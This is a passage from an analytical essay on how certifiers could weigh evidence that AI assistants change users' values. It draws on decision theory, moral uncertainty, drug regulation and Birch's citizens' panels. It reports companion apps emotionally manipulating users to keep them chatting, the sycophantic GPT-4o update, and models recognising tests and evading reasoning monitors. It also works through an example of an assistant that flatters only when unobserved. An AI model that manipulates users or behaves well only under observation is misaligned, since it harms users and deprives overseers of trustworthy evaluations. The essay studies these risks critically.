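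An objector could use this experiment to show that a chatbot can shift moral judgements in a few minutes. It is weaker evidence about ordinary assistants, because nobody tells an ordinary assistant to change its users' morals. The sample was also small and young. All the scenarios involved strangers, and someone may be much harder to persuade about her own father than about an imaginary manager.

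In the control rounds, people rated a scenario and then talked about cats and dogs, so the experiment can't separate the chatbot's steering from the effect of thinking about the scenario for five more minutes. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and a person who starts with an extreme rating might move that way after any reasonable discussion. A better control would have been a chatbot that discussed the scenario without taking a side.

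Extreme ratings also tend to drift towards the average when people repeat them, even if nothing has happened in between. The researchers checked for this by looking at control ratings that had started high. These barely moved during the session, so drift does not explain the immediate effect. But they fell over the following two weeks, so drift could account for part of the lasting change.

One of the reported numbers also looks wrong. For the main comparison, the paper gives a test statistic of t = 3.514 for 51 people and an effect size, Cohen's d, of 0.181. When researchers compare the same people under two conditions, they usually get d by dividing t by the square root of the number of people:

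3.514 / √51 ≈ 0.49

Another common formula divides the difference between the averages by the typical spread of the scores and gives about 0.85. Neither result is close to 0.181. The mistake, if it is one, makes the effect look smaller than it was, so it doesn't undermine the finding. Still, a certifier would want to see the data before relying on the size of the effect.

Participants found the persuasive chatbot and the control chatbot equally likeable and convincing, and the paper also concludes from this that they did not notice the manipulation. That doesn't follow, because people can notice that someone is trying to persuade them and still like that person.

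Other experiments come closer to everyday use. In one from 2025, summarised by Sharma and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues found that talking to a sycophantic AI made people with real interpersonal conflicts less willing to reconcile. This is probably the most useful result for the woman's brother, since the AI took the user's side, much as her assistant did. But being less willing to reconcile after a quarrel is not the same as giving up a belief about what children owe their parents.

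Two further randomised trials, by Luettgau and colleagues and by Kirk and colleagues, studied people who used AI over a longer period. According to the same summary, neither found a clear long-term benefit to well-being. Developers who argue that refusing an assistant would deprive people of an important source of support also bear the burden of proving that claim, and these trials don't help them meet it.

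Warning people may not help much either. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* cites a 2026 study in which AI writing assistants with a built-in bias shifted people's attitudes on social issues, even when the researchers had told them about the bias.

### What outsiders can find without the developer's help

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested what companion apps do when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, play the user, exchange four messages with a companion, and then say it was leaving. They did this 200 times on each of six popular apps, and two of the researchers read the replies.

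On five of the apps, an average of 37.4 percent of the replies were manipulative, with rates ranging from 13.5 percent on Chai to 59 percent on PolyBuzz. (The abstract gives 43 percent, which doesn't match these results.) Some companions complained that the user was leaving too soon or claimed to need him. Others wrote as if physically holding him back. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, produced no manipulative replies, so companion apps can evidently work without them.

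The researchers then tested whether the replies keep people chatting. They had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. After a polite farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. When the companion said it wanted to "say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. Curiosity and anger helped explain why people stayed, but enjoyment did not. In a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

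In a later experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and said how they would react. Clingy or controlling replies made them more inclined to quit the app and warn others. The "one more thing" reply did not, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. So the tactic that kept people longest was also one of the least likely to cause complaints, which makes it harder to catch with any system that relies on users to report problems.

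This research did not require the app companies to cooperate. A worried relative could not do it alone, but a university or a consumer group could, and the result would be strong enough to trigger a presumption under a rule based on warning signs. The research shows that the apps pressure people to stay, but De Freitas and colleagues did not measure whether anyone's values changed. A person can lose a minute and a half to such an app without their values changing.

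Outsiders can also ask users for their conversations. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 114 conversation histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. They assessed separately whether users relied on the AI in a worrying way, for instance by leaving important judgements to it, and whether the conversation showed any resulting harm. Worrying reliance appeared in 63.2 percent of the histories and observable harm in 10.5 percent.

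If a certifier had used reliance as a proxy for harm, it would have flagged harm about six times as often as harm appeared in the text. Some harm may not have appeared in the text. The donors may also differ from other users, since only about half of the people in the original survey agreed to share their conversations. Of the histories with usable dates, half covered less than about three hours, which is too short to study a change that takes six months.

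### Models that recognise a test

Audits like the one of the companion apps depend on an assistant treating a pretend user as it would a real one, which is becoming harder to assume. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, making reliable testing before release more difficult. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing that it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

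Suppose an assistant flatters its users in 30 percent of real conversations about their families, but recognises nine out of ten tests and never flatters in those. A tester would see flattery in only 3 percent of the test conversations. If the limit were 5 percent, the assistant would pass even though its rate in real conversations is six times the limit.

Test awareness weakens developers' evidence more than objectors'. If an assistant manipulates a pretend user, the result still counts against it, because it may have known it was being watched and did so anyway. But if it behaves well, the certifier can't be sure that it treats real users the same way.

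The obvious remedy is to study real conversations, as Sharma and colleagues did, but a developer has none until people are using the assistant, and a strict safety-first rule requires the evidence before then. A certifier could therefore allow a limited release to a few thousand volunteers who know they are in a trial. The volunteers' questions would be real, so they would give the assistant fewer signs that it was being tested.

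### What each side could show today

How much anyone can show depends heavily on the claim:

| Claim | Could someone produce evidence now? | Would it convince a certifier? |
|---|---|---|
| An app pressures or deceives its users | Yes, by auditing the app or searching its conversations | Often |
| A chatbot told to shift moral judgements can do so | Yes, with a modest experiment | Probably, at least for short-term shifts |
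| An ordinary assistant changes its users' values over several months | Some, mostly indirect | Rarely |
| An ordinary assistant does not change its users' values | Some, if the developer searches its conversations | Rarely |
| A change in values was harmful, or harmless | Yes, through interviews and argument | Only if the certifier accepts the criterion |

Both sides can therefore often meet a burden of production. The developer can search its own conversations, and objectors can bring audits, experiments and donated histories. Such evidence is enough for a certifier to take the question seriously. But both sides find a burden of persuasion much harder to meet when the case concerns an honest assistant that people use for months.

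More money would help the developer, but only up to a point. Suppose, as in the earlier example of an outside trial, that 10 percent of people would loosen their views without an assistant, and that the assistant has no effect. To have an 80 percent chance of showing, at the usual 5 percent level, that the assistant adds no more than two percentage points, a developer needs a trial with about 2,800 people in each group. A large company could afford that trial, but it would not rule out the 200,000 affected users in that example. To show that the assistant adds no more than 1 person in 1,000, the developer would need about 1.1 million people in each group and would have to survey all of them about their values twice.

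A developer can avoid the larger trial by asking users directly whether they disown a change, as in the invented safety case where 4 out of 10,000 did. Ten thousand interviews are expensive but possible. However, someone who rejects the later-self test will not accept them as a substitute for the trial.

Objectors have a slightly easier task if the effect is large. A shift of ten percentage points would show up in a trial with a few hundred people. But they have to find volunteers who will spend months either using an assistant or going without one. By the time objectors publish, the developer may have replaced the model.

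Some of the evidence is missing because nobody has required it. Sharma and colleagues have published their instructions and rating scales, so other developers can run the same search on their own conversations. They also recommend interviewing users, following people across many conversations and running randomised trials. A certifier could make all of this part of the burden of production and fairly refuse a developer that hadn't done it. It would be harder to justify refusing a developer that had done it and got an unclear result, because almost any honest developer would currently get one.

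## Which mistake costs more, and can it be undone

When the evidence is unclear, a certifier might approve an assistant that turns out to be harmful or refuse one that would have been harmless. How sure it should be of harm before refusing depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other.

### The probability at which to refuse

In 1968, the law professor John Kaplan worked out a rule of this kind for trials. A jury may convict an innocent person or acquit a guilty one. Kaplan multiplied the harm from each mistake by the chance of making it, and argued that the jury should choose the verdict with the lower expected harm.

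The same steps work for certification. Let p be the probability that an assistant is harmful, A the loss from wrongly approving it, and R the loss from wrongly refusing it.

1. If the certifier approves the assistant, the expected cost is p × A.
2. If the certifier refuses it, the expected cost is (1 − p) × R.
3. Refusing is better when p × A is greater than (1 − p) × R, which rearranges to:

p > R / (R + A)

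If a wrongful approval is nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal (R is 1 and A is 9), the certifier should refuse once the probability of harm exceeds 10 percent. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent, as in most civil courts. Ligertwood's *The Uncertainty of Proof* gives a criminal example in which convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so the jury should be more than 10/11 (about 91 percent) sure of guilt before convicting.

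The standard of proof should depend on how bad each mistake is relative to the other, not on how bad they are in total. Kaplow (2012) points out in *Burden of Proof* that raising the stakes on both sides in the same proportion doesn't change the standard. An assistant with 100 million users could do far more harm than one with a thousand, but refusing it would also deprive far more people of its help. The number of users alone is therefore no reason to use a stricter standard.

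The rule also shows how much worse one mistake must be than the other to justify each placement of the burden. In the earlier example of an 80 percent standard, a developer that carried the burden lost whenever the probability of harm was above 20 percent, which makes sense if a wrongful approval is four times as bad as a wrongful refusal. When objectors carried the burden, the threshold was 80 percent, which makes sense only if a wrongful refusal is four times as bad as a wrongful approval.

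A presumption can be justified even if it is usually wrong, provided the mistakes it prevents are bad enough. In the invented example of 1,000 assistants, 80 corrupting assistants and 180 innocent ones showed a warning sign, so presuming that every assistant with the sign is corrupting would be wrong in 180 of 260 cases. But if a wrongful approval is nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal, refusing all 260 causes 180 units of loss and avoids 720.

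One way to get a number like nine draws on Kaplow's analysis of licences. The gain from stopping a harmful activity is the harm it would have done minus the benefit people would have got from it. Suppose an assistant gives its users a benefit of 1, and does harm of 10 if it also corrupts their values. Wrongly refusing it then loses a benefit of 1, and wrongly approving it does a net harm of 9. The threshold is the benefit divided by the harm, so two people who agree about the harm can still disagree about the threshold if one thinks the assistant is much more useful.

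### Does the rule suit a certifier?

Kaplow thinks this kind of weighing is wrong for most lawsuits. In those cases, courts judge what people have already done, but how the standard of proof will affect what people do next is more important. Requiring less evidence deters more harmful acts but also discourages harmless ones. The best standard balances these two effects.

Kaplow thinks licensing and drug approval are different because the decision determines whether something happens. A driving examiner should be surer about an applicant who wants to carry hazardous substances than about one who wants an ordinary licence. This is close to Kaplan's rule. A certifier of AI systems is in much the same position as the examiner.

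The prospect of being refused certification affects what companies try to make, as Kaplow notes about drug research. A developer that expects its assistant to fail for flattering users may train it to flatter less. Another may give up on a useful app for lonely people. Kaplan's rule takes the applications for certification as given, so a certifier would have to consider both effects separately.

Ligertwood objects that criminal courts don't work this way, and for good reason. Suppose the police charge a man with a criminal record, no job and no family during a spate of burglaries. A jury might think that freeing him if he is guilty would do great harm, and that convicting him if he is innocent would do little. It could then convict him on slight evidence under Kaplan's rule. Tribe argues more generally in *Trial by Mathematics* that mathematical methods conflict with other values that trials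 should protect. These objections are weaker for certification, because refusing to certify a product doesn't punish anyone for something they may not have done.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”*, a course handout, notes that the best decision may lie between the two verdicts, but a court can't find someone partly liable in proportion to the evidence. A certifier can choose an intermediate option, such as approving an assistant for a few thousand users or for a year.

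### When the certifier doubts the criterion

So far, p has been the probability of something that everyone agrees is harmful. A certifier that is unsure what counts as harm can extend the rule by giving each account of harm a credence from 0 to 1, based on how likely it thinks that account is to be right. It then multiplies each credence by the probability that the assistant does harm on that account and adds up the results.

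In this invented example, two certifiers have read the same evidence about the ageing-parents assistant. For simplicity, each assumes that exactly one of three accounts is right.

| Account of corruption | Probability of harm on this account | First certifier's credence | Second certifier's credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user disowns the change afterwards | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| The assistant manipulated the user | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.35 |
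| The user would have objected beforehand | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Total probability of harm | | 0.16 | 0.077 |

The first certifier's total is (0.5 × 0.02) + (0.3 × 0.10) + (0.2 × 0.60), or 16 percent. With a threshold of 10 percent, the first certifier rejects the assistant and the second approves it. They agree about the data and about which account is most likely to be right, and differ only in how much weight they give the other accounts.

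Three quarters of the first certifier's total comes from the account it considers least likely. Anyone who gives the earlier-self account a credence above one in six will refuse the assistant, whatever they think of the other two. An objector therefore only has to keep one demanding account plausible, without proving it correct.

The certifiers might still disagree even with better evidence. Suppose a perfect trial shows that the assistant does harm on the earlier-self account but not on the other two. Each certifier's total then equals its credence in that account, which is 20 percent for the first certifier and 5 percent for the second.

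The developer could get the assistant approved without settling which account of harm is right. If it warned new users, as in the invented safety case, fewer people who would object would start using the assistant, and the probability of harm on the earlier-self account would fall. Once that probability was below 0.30, the first certifier would approve the assistant because its total would be below 10 percent.

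### Costs that may have no common scale

Both certifiers assumed that a wrongful approval costs 9 whichever account is right. Suppose the first certifier decides that a change the user would merely have objected to beforehand is less serious, and sets its cost at 3. The expected cost of approval becomes

(0.5 × 0.02 × 9) + (0.3 × 0.10 × 9) + (0.2 × 0.60 × 3) = 0.72

The expected cost of refusal is still 0.84, so the first certifier now approves the assistant too.

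Critics of this approach say that rival ethical theories may have no common unit, in which case it is unclear what could make 3 the right number. Under one theory, abandoning a duty to a parent may be a grave wrong, while under another, all that matters is whether the daughter endorses her own life. Neither theory provides a way to compare the two concerns on one scale. After more than half a century of argument, legal scholars still disagree about how bad a wrongful conviction is compared with a wrongful acquittal, even though they agree much more readily on what guilt is.

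Philosophers who study moral uncertainty, meaning doubt about which ethical theory is right, have offered several replies. The simplest is to act on the theory that seems most likely. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman have defended this approach. Both certifiers favour the later-self account, on which the probability of harm is only 2 percent, so both would approve the assistant. The approach avoids comparing theories, but a certifier would have to ignore what would be a terrible harm on another account it thought almost as likely.

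In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord propose rescaling theories that have no common unit, so that the options vary in value by the same amount under each theory. If the only options are approval and refusal, this amounts to a vote weighted by credence. The later-self account favours approval, the earlier-self account favours refusal, and the process account favours neither because it is exactly at the 10 percent threshold. Approval wins 0.5 to 0.2 for the first certifier and 0.6 to 0.05 for the second. The disadvantage is that, given equal credence, a theory on which the choice hardly matters counts as much as one on which it matters enormously.

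Another proposal, from Andrew Sepielli, is to set the scale using judgements that the theories share. On nearly every account, it was wrong for the assistant to lie to a frightened woman about her father's health. A certifier could treat that lie as equally bad on every account, then ask how much less bad the gentle change is on each. This seems the most practical reply for a certifier, which can collect such cases. However, the lie can be wrong for different reasons and to different degrees on two accounts, so treating it as equally bad on both is itself debatable.

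The first certifier has refused the assistant under one method and approved it under two others. So a certifier that publishes its threshold but not its method leaves out something that can decide whether an assistant is approved.

### Changes that nobody wants to undo

A wrongful approval is also worse the longer its damage lasts. If a certifier could spot a harmful assistant within weeks, and its effects disappeared when people stopped using it, A might fall from 9 to 1, which would raise the threshold from 10 percent to 50 percent. This is a good reason to be more cautious about irreversible harms, and Druzin and colleagues rely partly on it in their argument about human extinction.

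Extinction is irreversible because nobody would be left to repair the damage. A person whose values have changed could in principle change them back, but she may no longer want to. For the same reason, complaints are a poor safeguard. The more completely an assistant changes a person's values, the less likely she is to complain.

The values people already have can be as hard to escape as new ones, so certifiers shouldn't necessarily be especially strict about influences on people's values. A man who keeps a prejudice because a certifier refused to approve the assistant that would have talked him out of it doesn't miss the conversation and won't complain. Shielding people from influence can keep their values from changing, as in reward lock-in. Irreversibility therefore makes both mistakes worse, and if it worsens them in the same proportion, the threshold stays where it was.

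The risk of a mistake that can't be undone favours refusal only when the new values would be harder to give up than the old ones. That could happen if an assistant discouraged people from doubting the views it had encouraged, or if it moved millions of people towards the same view, leaving few to argue for the old one. An assistant that regularly presents the other side is less worrying in this respect, even if it changes just as many minds.

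The two mistakes also differ in what people can learn from them. If the certifier refuses the assistant, nobody finds out what six months of using it would have done. A limited release gives researchers a chance to find out while most people's values stay as they were. The certifier could ask volunteers to write down their views and reasons at the start. Rereading her own written argument a year later might help a volunteer more than reading an interviewer's summary.

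### How often have alarms been false?

Some evidence about the two mistakes comes from health and environmental regulation. Hansen and Tickner examined the common criticism that precaution leads governments to regulate imaginary risks. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a 2013 European Environment Agency report, they checked 88 alleged false alarms and concluded that only four were real false alarms.

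| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| People raised an alarm, but no regulator acted | 11 |
| The critics considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms had different consequences. In 1976, the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. By mid-December, health officials had received 107 reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, including six deaths, and the disease was more common among vaccinated people. The government spent over $100 million on the programme and paid $83 million in compensation. In the other cases, American officials put warning labels on saccharin, planted extra corn because they expected a crop disease to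 return in force, and were slow to allow companies to sterilise food with radiation.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. But they count a case as a false alarm only if there is "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the activity was harmless. This puts the burden of proof on whoever says an alarm was false, and it leaves the 32 undecided cases out of the count of false alarms. If all 32 risks turned out to be imaginary, and regulators had acted on every one, that count would rise from 4 to 36.

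Cox's *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) criticised an earlier version of the review, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Cox argued that the earlier paper labelled some highly uncertain risks as real, for instance by treating regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as facts. That could explain why the paper found so few false alarms. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but they stand by their main finding.

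The review also leaves out some of the harms of being too cautious. It counts the scare about the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine as an alarm without regulation, although vaccination rates fell in Britain. And because it lists only cases that critics had noticed, it probably misses useful products that never reached the market. The review shows that many famous complaints about precaution were weak, but we can't infer from it how often precaution goes wrong.

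Even an accurate count would not show whether regulators had been too cautious. If the threshold is 10 percent, a certifier that refuses an assistant with an 11 percent chance of being harmful will usually have stopped a harmless one. The decision can still be right, because approving a harmful assistant does much more damage than refusing a harmless one. Hansen and Tickner make a related point about saccharin. It causes bladder cancer in rats through a mechanism that seems irrelevant to people, but officials could not have known that when they ordered warning labels.

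None of the 88 cases concerned a change in values. In a case like that, people could accept all the evidence and still disagree about whether the alarm had been false.

### Thalidomide and late drugs

People who fear wrongful approval often point to thalidomide. Frances Kelsey's delay at the FDA spared many American families, and patients who had to use another sedative presumably lost little. When wrongful approval would do so much more harm than wrongful refusal, a regulator should refuse a drug even if the probability of harm is low.

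Delay can also kill people, though the victims are harder to identify. In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the law Congress passed after the thalidomide disaster had harmed patients more than it helped them, because companies introduced fewer new drugs. His estimate depended on the value of drugs that nobody had sold, which is hard to measure. AIDS patients in the 1980s were unusual because they knew what they were waiting for, and in October 1988 activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental treatments. For someone who will probably die within a year, a wrongful refusal may do more harm than a wrongful approval.

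The FDA eventually approved thalidomide in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy, with strict controls to keep it away from pregnant women. Approving the same drug had different consequences because different people would be taking it. A certifier could similarly approve an AI assistant for adults who want help with their work and refuse to approve it as a companion for lonely teenagers.

Both sides in the argument about drugs count deaths and injuries, but in the ageing-parents example the woman gains what the brother loses. A certifier could compare the two mistakes in the same way, but the history of drug approval doesn't show how bad either one would be.

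### The GPT-4o update

The closest example from AI, described in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, 2025. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had seen enough of this behaviour to change the model's instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

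Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers warned that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the standard tests generally looked good, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and none of the checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because of the users' reaction and later called this "the wrong call." A change in training that rewarded the model for answers users had rated with a thumbs up probably contributed to the sycophancy.

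The company has since promised to block releases based on proxy measurements or expert judgement, even when users' reactions look good. Under the decision rule, this lowered the probability of harm at which it would block a release.

The episode shows that a developer can sometimes reverse a wrongful approval within days, much faster than a regulator could recall a drug. This reduces the expected harm from approving a system, although many people may use it before its developer withdraws it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the rollback, puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. If the update encouraged someone to quit a job that weekend, restoring the old model did not get the job back. OpenAI reversed the update because the model's behaviour was conspicuous. Its account doesn't show whether anyone's values had changed or, if they had, whether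 they changed back.

A second withdrawal, in August 2025, was much harder. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most users. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 posts by only 381 accounts from the protest that followed. About 27 percent of the posts expressed an attachment to the model, and about 13 percent described depending on it for work or other tasks. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 after about two weeks' notice, according to Wu (2026) in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*.

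*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that tuning a model for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal. If so, complaints could mislead a certifier, because the assistants people depend on most emotionally would also have the most determined defenders. Many of the protesters saw the change from GPT-4o to GPT-5 as a loss, but OpenAI said the newer model had reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance."

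But the protesters may also have been right about what they had lost. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and many objected that OpenAI had taken away their choice. A certifier can't tell from protests alone whether a model has captured its users or served them well. Lai and Wu studied people's posts, and neither measured whether GPT-4o had changed anyone's values.

The two withdrawals differed because in April users got back a version they already knew. Time probably mattered too, since the April update lasted only a few days, while by August GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. A certifier that plans to correct its mistakes later should therefore schedule its first review for a time before people come to depend on the product.

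## Who should decide what counts as harm, and who should check

When a certifier schedules a review of an assistant, someone must choose the criterion for harm, and someone must judge whether the evidence meets it. These jobs require different qualifications. A statistician can work out whether an assistant loosened its users' views about their parents, but has no more authority than the woman's brother to say whether the change was bad. The people an assistant affects have a strong claim to help choose the criterion, but few of them could spot a flaw in a randomised trial.

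Several groups could do either job, and most have an obvious drawback:

| Who | Choosing the criterion | Judging the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Know the product best, but gain from a criterion it already meets | Hold the records, but gain from a favourable reading |
| Regulators | Can set one rule for everyone, but may have to take an official view of good values | Can demand records and hire specialists |
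| Courts | Can interpret a criterion, but usually need a legislature to write it and someone to sue | Have long practice in weighing evidence from two sides |
| Users | Know their own lives, but can't speak for their relatives | See only their own conversations, and may like the ones that worry researchers |
| A public body, such as a citizens' panel | Can include people who disagree, but takes time | Needs experts to explain the data |

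Users seem the natural people to choose the criterion for harm, since the values at stake are theirs, though the designer would still make part of the decision and a user's father, for example, would have no setting of his own. A user could pick her own test when she signs up, for instance by asking the assistant to warn her if her views about her family start to drift. The designer would then have to decide whether she can switch the warning off later. The setting enforces the earlier-self test if she can't, and comes close to the later-self test if she can.

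A regulator could decide for everyone what counts as harm, but that brings back the objection that the state shouldn't judge its citizens' values. The alternative is a public procedure that people can accept as fair even when they dislike the result.

### Agreeing on a procedure

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, argues that designers should look for principles that people can accept as fair while still disagreeing about morality, instead of trying to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. The leading Western theories all have implausible implications or leave important questions open. Even if someone found the true theory, evidence and argument would probably not convince everyone else. Thoughtful people go on disagreeing about how to live, which Rawls called the fact of reasonable pluralism.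 An AI system built on one doctrine would impose it on people who reject it, and if the technology is powerful, that could become a form of domination.

One option is to look for an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principle for different reasons. For example, some people believe in human rights because they think life is sacred, and others because they see rights as part of a contract between citizens and the state. But such agreement can be shallow. Gabriel cites a comparison of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, which found that they converged on five principles, including transparency and privacy, but differed widely on what the principles meant. The same would probably happen with a principle against corrupting users' values, which the woman and her brother could both sign and still keep arguing. A rule against lying to frightened users is more promising, because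 people with very different ideas about family would interpret it in much the same way.

Gabriel also considers Rawls's veil of ignorance. People imagine choosing principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or place in society, so nobody can choose rules that favour themselves. Someone who didn't know whether she would turn out to be the daughter, the brother, the father or a shareholder in the company would probably want the assistant to present both sides, since none of them would lose much by it. It is harder to say whether she would prefer the earlier-self test or the later-self test, because people tend to choose between those tests based on their moral beliefs, which the veil hides.

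The remaining option is to vote after public discussion. A vote can make a principle legitimate because people have actually endorsed it. However, majorities can contradict themselves, as the Marquis de Condorcet noticed in the 18th century. Suppose a panel splits into three equal groups:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Earlier self | Process | Later self |
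| B | Process | Later self | Earlier self |
| C | Later self | Earlier self | Process |

Two thirds of the panel prefer the earlier-self test to the process test, two thirds prefer the process test to the later-self test, and two thirds prefer the later-self test to the earlier-self test. Whichever test the panel adopts, there is another that most members prefer. If the panel votes on two tests and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the test.

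Gabriel accepts that no voting system is perfect, and he wants any procedure to allow for the possibility that most people are wrong. For example, if people in 1750 had written tests for harm, an assistant that turned users against slavery would have failed many of them.

### Deciding what to do about crabs

Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, works out a public procedure in much more detail, for a different problem. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Nobody can prove that a crab feels pain when a cook boils it alive, and Birch, a philosopher, doesn't expect further research to settle such questions conclusively. His procedure has four steps:

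1. Scientists agree on which theories deserve to be taken seriously, even if they can't agree on which is right.
2. Experts decide whether an animal is a "sentience candidate" in the light of those theories.
3. If it is, a citizens' panel judges which precautions are proportionate.
4. Elected representatives adopt, amend or reject the panel's advice, and everyone returns to the question at intervals or when important evidence appears.

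The theories in the first step are part of what Birch calls the zone of reasonable disagreement. He lists five positions. The most restrictive is that sentience requires brain mechanisms that only primates have. The least restrictive is that a midbrain is enough, or anything that does a similar job, which may include part of an insect's brain. He excludes the view that a spinal cord could be sentient by itself because too little evidence supports it.

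An animal is a candidate if the evidence makes its sentience a realistic possibility that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough to help people design precautions. Crabs and adult insects qualify, but spiders don't yet, so Birch calls spiders an "investigation priority", meaning that researchers should look harder for evidence. He requires positive evidence because scientists understand sentience so poorly that they could rule out almost nothing. Anthropic and OpenAI have sometimes used a lower bar for dangerous capabilities, acting because they could not rule a danger out.

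Candidature obliges people to consider what they could reasonably do, but it doesn't lead automatically to a ban. On Birch's view, a cook who boils a crab alive without thinking about stunning it first is negligent or reckless, even if he sincerely believes that crabs feel nothing.

Birch gives the third step to ordinary citizens because he fears a "tyranny of expert values". When epidemiologists advised the British government to close schools in March 2020, they had to weigh the harm to children against the harm to people who might need intensive care. Birch objects that a few scientists had to make that judgment using their own values. He doesn't want professional ethicists to make such judgments either, though he thinks they can explain the options.

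He once shared the common doubt about whether the public could cope with technical subjects. Then he answered questions from public panels on genome editing in 2021 and 2022. Panel members deferred to experts about the science but often disagreed with them about values. They saw, for example, that editing animals to resist disease might entrench intensive farming.

### From crabs to daughters

Much of this would work for value corruption. The certifier could treat the four accounts of corruption as the zone of reasonable disagreement. An assistant would become a candidate if positive evidence made it a realistic possibility that the assistant corrupts its users on at least one of them. The ageing-parents assistant would probably qualify because of its habit of agreeing with whatever its users said last. A panel could then apply Birch's four tests to a precaution, such as requiring the assistant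 to present the case for taking in a parent:

| Test | Question | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Permissibility in principle | Does the precaution violate an absolute right or a shared moral limit? | Probably not, though an American developer might complain that the state was dictating speech |
| Adequacy | Does it reduce the risk to an acceptable level, or as far as any permissible option can? | It should help users whom the assistant would otherwise just agree with, but it may not satisfy people who prefer the earlier-self test |
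| Reasonable necessity | Does it avoid costs beyond what adequacy requires? | Yes, if users like the new version nearly as much |
| Consistency | Does it treat similar cases alike? | Only if the assistant also presents the other side to a daughter who is talking herself into giving up her job |

The panel can agree on a precaution without deciding which account of corruption is right. A member who favours the earlier-self test and one who favours the process test can both vote for it, much as people support human rights for different reasons.

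Birch can leave candidature to experts because it depends largely on evidence about brains and behaviour, although he admits that deciding what is irresponsible to ignore takes a value judgement. With value corruption, choosing which accounts to take seriously is almost entirely a value judgement, so the panel would have to help choose them.

Birch's five positions also run from least to most inclusive, so a cautious person can simply use the most inclusive one. The accounts of corruption can't be ranked this way, because someone might have objected beforehand to a change that involved no manipulation, and manipulation might produce a change she had always wanted. A cautious certifier would have to consider every account, and even a good teacher might then become a candidate. That is tolerable if being a candidate only starts a discussion, but not if it leads automatically to refusal.

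Lakhany objects that Birch can't both stay neutral between theories and guide action. Birch counts the view that all living things are conscious as reasonable, but then excludes plants by demanding scientific evidence that supporters of that view think irrelevant. Birch's answer in the book is that these supporters can keep their view and still accept that it is too speculative to act on for now. A certifier would face the same difficulty with someone who thinks that any moral influence from a machine is corrupting. If it takes this view seriously, it has to treat nearly every assistant as potentially harmful. If it sets the view aside, it should admit that it has taken a side, since no workable procedure can be neutral between all views.

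### A precaution for the models themselves

Birch's framework also covers AI systems, and one developer, Anthropic, has already taken a precaution on behalf of its models. In October 2026, it announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards them, effective November 12. Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026) reports that the ban applies only to extreme cases, not to ordinary frustration, dark creative themes or research. Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, that is, whether their interests matter for their own sake.

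The ban takes very little away from users, so it is easy to call proportionate if there is a realistic possibility that the models suffer. That possibility is harder to judge for a chatbot than for a crab because, as Birch warns, an AI system or its designer may learn which signs people treat as evidence of sentience and produce them.

Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026), he also calls protecting their welfare "very dangerous", because models trained to believe their welfare matters will be very hard to control. The argument about control should concern even people who think the models might suffer, since it is about the harm that protecting them could do. But it is stronger against teaching a model to value its own welfare than against a rule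 for users, which need not change the training.

Anthropic made this decision itself, including the exceptions. That matters little for such a mild precaution. But Birch suspects that stronger welfare protections for AI may eventually need a referendum, because their consequences for society would be so large.

### Objections to citizens' panels

A majority could use a panel to enforce its own values. If most members think that leaving a religion is a form of corruption, they might call an assistant harmful for helping people leave. Birch's first test would block some rules like this, because it excludes anything that violates absolute rights in international law, including freedom of thought, conscience and religion. A panel also has less room to impose its values if it can only choose between precautions.

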